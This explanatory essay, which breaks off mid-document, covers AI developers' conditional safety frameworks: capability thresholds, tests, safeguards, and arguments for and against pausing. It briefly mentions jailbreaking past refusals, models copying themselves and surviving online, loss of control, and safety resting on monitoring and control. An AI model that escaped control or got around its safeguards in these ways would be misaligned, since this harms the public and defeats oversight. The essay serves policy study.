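# Conditional Continuation of AI Development: Do Good Plans for Detecting and Answering Danger Justify Proceeding While Risk Is Low?

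## What a conditional commitment to continue is

Conditional continuation means continuing AI development only while risk is low and there is a plan to detect and respond to any increase in it. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted policies of this kind. Each company names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises to add protections or stop if a model has them. People who study AI risk disagree sharply about whether such policies justify building ever more capable systems.

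The companies in question are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software and answer questions about virology. A model learns from very large amounts of data during a long computation called training, and it develops some abilities that nobody planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes such abilities as hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. So a developer mostly has to build and test its next model to find out whether it is dangerous.

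### The claim in three parts

The argument for conditional continuation is that risk from present models is low, that the developer would detect any rise in risk, and that it would then respond in time, by stopping if necessary.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another. A model's failure on a biology test supports the claim that risk is low, but has no bearing on whether the company would give up a profitable launch. Whether a warning comes "in time" also depends on how long the company takes to respond. Suppose a company's models will become dangerous in March and the company needs six months to put protections in place. The warning then has to come by the previous September, and even a perfectly accurate test result in January is too late. A company whose tests give little warning therefore needs its protections ready beforehand.

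"Low risk" can also mean two things. A model may pose little risk because it cannot do serious harm, or because it can but safeguards make that harm unlikely. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

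The early case for continuing was that models lacked dangerous abilities. When Anthropic (2023) published its first safety policy, it judged that its model Claude 2 did not yet appear to present significant risks of catastrophe. By 2025 that argument was weakening. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For that danger at least, the claim that risk is low now refers to the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. This is harder to establish because it depends on the safeguards holding up against people who are trying to break them.

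### The dangers in view

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic set the scale in its first one at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with an AI model as the direct cause. Four dangers come up again and again in such documents:

- **Biological and chemical weapons:** a model could stand in for an expert adviser, so that many more people could make and release a weapon of mass destruction.
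- **Cyberattack:** a model could carry out attacks on computer systems largely by itself, which would put serious attacks within reach of people who lack the skill for them.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
- **Automated AI research:** AI that does the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has safeguards for them.

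The selection leaves out a lot. Bengio and colleagues point out that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual imagery receive less emphasis. Some of this is because advance promises suit dangers that would come as a few discrete catastrophes but are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. For those harms, noticing and reacting may work better.

### The if-then commitment

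An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability and, where necessary, to delay or halt release, development or both until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the standard short form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way of getting that help from it.

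The "if" half of the promise is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a follow-up to the primer, lists six candidates.

In the primer's weapons example, the threshold is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. If a model reaches that level, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

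Neither safeguard is enough alone. Users can often get around a model's refusals with certain patterns of dialogue (jailbreaking), and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep a copy of it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

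The ideal experiment for finding out whether a model has reached the threshold would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that responsibly, so developers mostly rely on capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) that are easier than the real task, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards obligatory when tests put a model near the threshold. He also concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a capability, since better prompting or further training may reveal it later.

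An if-then commitment appeals to people who disagree about AI, because someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who thinks it will never come can both sign the same promise. But both have to trust the test for that capability. Karnofsky grants that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent.

### Three things a developer can stop

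"Stopping" can mean halting a model's release, its internal use or its training. Halting release keeps the model from customers, though the company's staff may keep using it. Halting internal use takes it away from staff too. Halting training means the company stops making the model more capable or does not start training the next model.

The difference matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. In its first policy, Anthropic separated deployment risks, which arise when customers or staff use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing it. The model might escape during internal use, or a thief might take the weights even if the company withholds the release.

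METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, applied the same reasoning to a model that could help with bioweapons. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer that cannot prevent such misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot secure the model's weights must protect them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. For capabilities that could cause human extinction, METR envisioned an indefinite pause.

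When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. The comparison fits a halted release well, but it fits a halted training run rather badly because nobody expects a car maker that finds a fault to stop designing cars, only to delay the sale. The promise to stop building is the unusual and expensive part of conditional continuation.

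### From a proposal to a dozen frameworks

The idea developed in the second half of 2023. The British government, which was preparing the first international AI safety summit, was urging companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling". In the field, "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. METR, called ARC Evals until it became a separate organisation that December, was advising several parties on similar policies.

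Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September and credited ARC Evals with the underlying framework. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, with stricter requirements at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet the requirements, and called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British initiative. It did not define the higher levels at the outset. It promised to define each one before training models that reached the level below, and admitted that this amounted to "building the airplane while flying it".

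METR's general proposal followed a week later. METR asked five things of a good policy:

- **Limits:** which observations would show that going on is unsafe?
- **Protections:** which measures are necessary to contain the risk?
- **Evaluation:** how will the developer catch early warning signs?
- **Response:** is the developer prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly?
- **Accountability:** how can others verify that the developer keeps its word?

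METR expected the approach to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, because development would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not. METR made this conditional on the evaluations being accurate enough, and acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building such evaluations.

The proposal also allowed that a developer that had exhausted other ways of preventing danger from its rivals might in some scenarios keep scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR never offered the policies as a replacement for law. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and a month after publication it revised the text because readers feared METR would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate global one.

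OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the following months. The largest public promise came on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed it, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Under the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They may develop and deploy a system further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

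The pledge is strongly worded, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and makes its own assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the pledge and said in the same government announcement that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. At the close of the summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

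The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and many of the actions in them take the if-then form. They differ in where they set the thresholds, how often they require tests, and how drastic the last resort is. Some provide for deleting a model's weights, others only for a pause. The frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power.

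Outside checks on whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited, and Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how well the frameworks work. The European Union and California have begun to make some of these practices legally required. The frameworks also keep changing. For example, Anthropic replaced its own with a substantially different version in February 2026.

### The positions

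*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends rough early commitments that companies improve as they learn. Karnofsky thinks risk management could take decades to mature, which makes it look unrealistic either to delay AI until then or to let development run without restrictions in the meantime. He discloses in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to Anthropic and OpenAI.

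The debate has since divided into five positions. Defenders of conditional continuation hold that a developer may proceed while risk is low if it has a credible plan to detect and respond to a rise in risk. Others would make the conditions depend on what rivals do, because they think a careful developer that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead. A third group wants development to stop before any threshold is reached, because they doubt that the tests will give warning or that companies will act on it. A fourth group wants governments or joint agreements, rather than companies, to set the rules and pace for all frontier developers. A fifth group would continue without any promise to slow down, because they consider the severe risks too speculative or the benefits of speed too large.

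## How thresholds, tests and required safeguards are specified

A complete if-then commitment specifies nine things: a threat model (an account of who could cause the harm and how), a capability threshold, a test that serves as a proxy for the threshold, a safety margin, a testing schedule, the required safeguards, the action to take if they are missing, the people who decide, and any exceptions. If a company leaves one of these vague, it can technically keep its promise and still run the risk it promised to avoid. Karnofsky's example of a model that guides a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon illustrates what each part has to do.

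### One threshold from start to finish

The threat model in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer starts from the claim that a trained person could make some of these weapons on a modest budget and without rare materials. That person might also be able to coach a beginner remotely through messages, pictures and video. Few people have the training, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. A model that could do the coaching would remove this limit.

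The threshold loses its purpose if one of the claims behind it is wrong. For instance, experts disagree about how easily an individual could make a biological weapon, and strict controls on synthetic DNA might stop even a novice with perfect advice.

The capability threshold expresses the threat model as a level of ability. Karnofsky's later sketch of tripwires gives criteria for choosing that level. The capability should be one that belongs to a plausible threat model, might emerge fairly soon, and can be described precisely enough for someone to design a test for it. The potential damage should be very large, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as the risk looks plausible, without needing to promise them in advance.

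Help with fraud probably fails the damage criterion. Banks would respond to the first wave of cases by improving their fraud detection, perhaps with the same AI, before losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky provisionally accepts six capabilities:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
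- making professional persuasion, such as election campaigning, far more effective per dollar
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

He offered the list to start a debate about where to set the thresholds, and no in-depth public analysis yet supported any of the six.

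Developers next need to test the model, but nobody can responsibly have novices try to make the weapon, so they use substitutes. The closest substitute in the primer has novices perform laboratory tasks as hard as the steps of weapons production, but with a harmless organism. This is slow and expensive. Researchers can also put a human expert in the model's place, let some participants message the expert, and see where people get stuck. The transcripts supply material for quick automated tests, such as whether a model can look at a participant's photo of a failing experiment and diagnose the problem as the expert did. Plain questions about chemistry and biology are the cheapest test.

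Passing a test that is easy to run is weak evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, so Karnofsky's sketch pairs each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for decisions. For a threshold about weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the ability, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has it, and act accordingly.

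The primer gives few figures for the other parts. Karnofsky does not say how close to the threshold a model must be before safeguards are required, or how often to test. To check safeguards against misuse, a company can have a red team try to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and approve the safeguards only if the team fails. A company that cannot meet the standard must not offer or store the model. Under the 2024 policies, the companies made these decisions themselves and informed their boards. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause for cases where a developer outside the system is about to build a more capable model.

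### Anthropic's numbers and what replaced them

In its first policy, Anthropic set figures for the margin and the schedule. It measured a model's growth by its effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation that training would have taken without improvements in methods. For example, a company that finds a training method twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

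Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model passes a test at 99 units and is next tested at 396, where the test triggers while the model is still about a third short of the dangerous level. The scheme depends on effective compute tracking the dangerous ability, and on the tests triggering where Anthropic intended.

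If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level were ready, training could continue. If they were not, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests with the board's approval and resume. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would decide whether to delete them. This procedure is unusually concrete, but it lets Anthropic decide whether a test gave a false alarm, even though Anthropic has an interest in resuming training.

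Anthropic changed the figures after a year, when it revised the policy in October 2024. It dropped the sixfold margin, disclosing that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it and that its techniques could not confidently predict any such margin. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

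Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaces a fixed trigger with a requirement that the company make the case that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had reached it. The case must include a map of the likely threats, tests showing that the model lacks the relevant skills, evidence that researchers cannot elicit those skills from a version of the model without safety training, and an informal forecast of how results will change before the next round of testing. The company must run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

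The newer rule is stricter in that doubt counts against the company. It is also harder to check from outside, because Anthropic's policy no longer specifies which test result would count as reaching the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case succeeds. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before going ahead. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the officer decides how to interpret it.

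Even the assessment schedule is somewhat loose. Anthropic promises to "routinely" make a preliminary check that determines whether a full assessment is due. In the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected to the word and asked for a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they did not understand the objection.

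The 2025 policy requires two sets of safeguards for the weapons threshold, both at a level called ASL-3. The first set protects against misuse, and red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic concedes that a company may be unable to show this if it releases a model's weights or lets untrusted users retrain the model freely. The second set must prevent theft by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It need not stop sophisticated insiders, states that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expects this security work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

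If the required safeguards are missing, Anthropic may use interim measures that give "the same level of assurance", such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for some topics. If it cannot do so, it must withdraw the model from use or, if the security is inadequate, delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any equally or more capable model, but only until the security standard is in place. Missing safeguards against misuse do not by themselves stop training.

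### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. A model that could help the novice in Karnofsky's example would be at the High level, where OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. In biology and chemistry, a model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement.

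OpenAI chooses which risk areas to cover by criteria much like Karnofsky's, but its list is shorter. It dropped persuasion in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the capability poorly understood.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has written the standard. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written standard alone would not be enough. But OpenAI judges what is sufficient, and in April 2025 it had not yet written the standard. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the responses at Critical are missing and finds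 no details of the capability tests either.

In December 2023, OpenAI allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards, so a model with critical abilities could stay in development if safeguards lowered its score enough. The 2025 wording bases the halt on the model's abilities rather than its score after safeguards.

OpenAI also changed what triggers a test. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes OpenAI's 2023 plan to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 framework mostly ties testing to deployment. It requires tests for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier even if only staff use it, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI tests earlier in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

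Automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, so no score is decisive on its own. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the group is in doubt, it can ask for deeper research. OpenAI's framework has no rule like Anthropic's, which treats a threshold as reached unless the company can rule it out.

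That difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an upcoming model called Astra. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. A companion document from OpenAI (2026), published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, kept the framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced only in August that the company would revise the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as under way, so the promised update was still unfinished when a model may already have reached the Critical level.

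### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company promised to design "early warning evaluations" that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached one. The quoted passage does not specify how large the buffer should be.

The framework described a range of security and deployment measures but did not assign them to particular thresholds. Google DeepMind would choose measures case by case, and intended to set fixed measures for each threshold later. This makes its commitment about what to do when a threshold is reached much looser than the one in Anthropic's policy.

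If a model set off an early warning before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. The company could therefore respond to a warning by testing again, which may be sensible when the first test was crude. Anthropic's 2023 procedure allowed something similar, but Anthropic had to pause training while it investigated, whereas Google DeepMind's wording lets it run the new test instead of pausing.

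### The same danger in four wordings

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help novices make a weapon. Their definitions differ from Karnofsky's and from one another in whom they describe and what they compare the model with.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Time and money | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer | Someone with a college education but no deep expertise | Perhaps $50,000 and six months | No year given | A substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent |
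| Anthropic, 2025 | People with a basic science or engineering background | Funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly" assists |
| OpenAI, 2025, High level | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A non-expert | Not stated | "Other means" | "Significantly" enables |

A model that helped a novice far more than the tools of 2021, but only slightly more than the online resources of 2023, would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's. Fixed years do make gradual increases in danger easier to notice. If a company compared each new model with the previous year's models, each increase might look small while the total danger grew.

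"Significantly" and "meaningful" have no numerical definition. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it keeps a confidential list of the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. There are good reasons not to publish such a list, but without it outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is. Karnofsky's figure of 10 percent is clearer, but nobody can responsibly measure it directly.

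### Thresholds for extreme security

The safeguards for the novice threshold only need to hold off fairly ordinary attackers. Companies find it much harder to write commitments about capabilities that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), describes the problems that companies raise when METR advises them. Many frameworks use a scale from RAND, a research institute, whose third level is meant to deter non-state hackers from stealing a model's weights. The levels above it are meant to deter states, and experts disagree about whether a company can do that or how long it could hold out against them.

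Some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting such requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the entire team to security. Companies also want to know which specific tests can serve as proxies for each threshold.

The usual trigger for state-level security is the automation of AI research. Early frameworks focused more on models that could copy themselves and survive on the internet. Painter came to see automated research as the more important turning point, because a company whose AI improves itself can no longer be confident about what its systems can't do. For example, a low score on a biology test gives little assurance if the model could soon build a successor that passes.

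But the two companies describe that trigger very differently. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls the speed measure a lagging indicator. At that pace, a new model generation takes about four weeks, so roughly three generations would have passed before there were three months of evidence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a lower speed threshold, a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The threshold also counts as reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the speed test is met only if progress actually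 accelerates. If other obstacles would have halved the pace of progress but automated research kept it steady, the test would not be met, even though AI would be doubling the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend may well stay steady.

The safeguards for these thresholds were even less settled than the thresholds themselves. In 2025, Anthropic expected its most advanced research threshold to require at least the ASL-4 security standard, but it had not yet published that standard's details. OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards.

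Painter also doubted that tests could support such thresholds for much longer. In a METR study, AI agents did about as well on AI research tasks as human experts had done in the first two hours of an eight-hour attempt. If models soon pass even tests that take months to design, companies will no longer be able to use failed tasks as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Painter suggested other triggers, such as how heavily a company's own researchers rely on the model, or reports of incidents. Safety arguments would then have to rest more on monitoring and control of the model.

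### Capability, risk or computing power

The thresholds discussed so far describe what a model can do. A company or government can also set a threshold on the risk itself, or on the amount of computation used in training.

A capability threshold, such as the one for novice weapon-makers, gives testers something definite to look for. Its weakness is that the danger of a given ability also depends on conditions outside the model. Better disease surveillance lowers the risk, and a larger number of users raises it. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore allowed the company to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous.

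A risk threshold sets a direct limit on how much danger is acceptable. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing thousands of people by more than one in 100,000. This is closer to what the public cares about, and it takes into account safeguards and outside defences as well as the model's abilities. But someone has to estimate that risk. There has been no attack of this kind with an AI adviser to learn from, so the estimate would rest on guesses about how many people would try, how many would succeed and how often the safeguards would fail. Karnofsky, who uses rough damage figures to choose capability thresholds, expects judgements about likelihood to play a large role however much the analysis improves.

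A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But computation is a poor guide to danger when methods are improving. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Together these make about 35-fold growth a year, of which a threshold on computation alone would have missed a factor of about eight. Effective compute is meant to include these improvements, but a company can only estimate it by testing the model, so a threshold based on it is less simple to apply.

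The three kinds of threshold work best together. Anthropic's 2025 policy used growth in effective compute to decide when to test, capabilities to decide when to require stronger safeguards, and a looser standard of "acceptable" risk to decide what those safeguards had to achieve.

The 2026 policy relies much more on arguments about risk, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. For the novice weapons threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it for this threshold, but does not guarantee that it will. The standard can adapt to dangers and defences that nobody foresaw, but it depends heavily on who judges the argument. At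 Anthropic, that is normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

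## The case for continuing while risk is low

The main public defence of conditional continuation dates from October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first scaling policy. Many people who worried about AI wanted an immediate pause. Three people who had worked on scaling policies wrote essays explaining why they backed a conditional pause instead.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea's intellectual content, made the central claim in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He judged the risk at the time low enough that it was "defensible for companies or countries to continue AI development" if they had a good enough plan for noticing and responding if risk rose.

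The other two writers had ties to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), discloses that he is a research scientist there and helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP, an early name for a safety framework). Karnofsky, who wrote *We're Not Ready* (2023), discloses the same marriage and financial interests that he does in his later work.

### The premises

Put together with what its defenders have added since, the argument has five premises:

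1. Present models add little to the risk of catastrophe.
2. More capable models teach researchers things about safety that weaker models cannot.
3. Stopping early gives up benefits and spends political support that would achieve more later.
4. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree in advance on what should trigger a stop.
5. The developer will detect a dangerous rise in risk in time and respond adequately.

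If all five are true, the developer is justified in continuing. This argument differs from a case for simply continuing because it includes a promise to detect danger and respond to it.

Opponents dispute different premises. Critics who want development to stop before any threshold is reached deny that developers will notice danger and act in time, and some also deny that risk is low today. Advocates of government rules doubt that a company will respond adequately when doing so would disadvantage only that company. People who would make the conditions depend on rivals' actions question whether stopping unilaterally is an adequate response. Those who would continue without any promise see no need for a trigger.

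### Low risk, for the time being

Christiano thought developers lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and the security even to train them safely. Unless protections improved, he thought, developers would need to pause at some point. His first premise was therefore about the models of 2023, and someone has to establish it again for each new generation.

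In the discussion under his essay, he said he saw a small but non-negligible risk of catastrophe before models reached ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic's policy first required much stronger safeguards. If he had had a vote, he would have lowered the threshold or required stricter protections for any system larger than Meta's LLaMA.

Another participant, who had helped draft Anthropic's testing methods, estimated a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000 that the right software tools and extra training could overcome key limitations of the AI agents of the day. This person agreed that continuing was defensible for an individual company or country, but did not think it sensible for the world as a whole. This narrows the argument a good deal, because a company may be justified in continuing given what everyone else is doing, even if the world would be better off if everyone stopped.

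### What stronger models teach

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the boldest claim for the second premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents, nor were they capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, offer an almost endless supply of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

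Karnofsky disagreed at the time. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying the best models of 2023, and he gave this as one reason he had come to favour a global pause. He acknowledged that some people think further scaling is important for safety work, since much alignment research will go better with more advanced systems.

The two claims are compatible if researchers could learn something from the models of 2023 and can learn far more from those of 2026. But then the second premise supports continuing only up to a point. Once models are good enough to study, researchers can learn from them without building stronger ones, and the premise becomes a reason to slow down and do the research. Amodei himself now calls for slower progress.

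### What an early stop would cost

One reason to continue is that stopping would mean losing benefits. METR expected that a model able to help with biological weapons would probably be able to help with medical research too. If a developer can block the harmful use and prevent theft of the model, withholding it would deny people that help with research.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on AI in a personal capacity, builds on an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to compare the harm of delay with its benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end those deaths, a year's delay exposes the average living person to a 0.75 percent chance of dying. The delay is worth it for that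 person only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation would instead worry that another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, could end it during the delay. Carlsmith puts the chance of that at roughly 0.1 percent a year. On either view, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

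Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, so his arithmetic doesn't support going faster. But it does mean that the value of a pause depends on how much each year of it improves safety. If Amodei is right that there was little to study in 2023, pausing for a year then might not have reduced risk by even a tenth of a point.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, made the fullest case against an early pause in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He would not have signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, though he supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks extra time is most useful when AI is powerful and changing fast, especially once it can automate AI research. At that stage, he argues, having two years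 instead of two months for certain alignment work could make an enormous difference.

Suppose the critical period would last two months. A six-month pause during it would give researchers eight months, four times as long. If the critical period is still five years away, the same pause now would add only a tenth to the time they have to prepare.

Shulman also worries that if only the companies most concerned about extinction pause, those least concerned will gain influence. He expects much greater political momentum for action once there is clear evidence of spectacular capabilities, and he thinks an early voluntary pause could rule out a later one. He might take a different view of a binding international agreement that all the great powers supported.

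Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite view of politics. He thinks using political influence can increase it rather than use it up. American presidents who get their agenda through Congress tend to gain influence by doing so, and he expects modest early commitments on AI to make stronger ones easier in the same way. But by that reasoning, an early pause that went well could also have made later pauses easier. Hubinger would have to reply that such a pause wasn't achievable, which is a weaker objection than Shulman's claim that it would have been a waste.

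The case for waiting also assumes that clear evidence will arrive in time. Karnofsky, who has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, now doubts this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that risk is low but nobody can convincingly show that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer adequately show that its model posed little risk of helping with weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects the grey zone to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused alone inside it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. If he is right, the political support that Shulman wants to save may be missing when AI becomes dangerous.

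### A trigger agreed in advance

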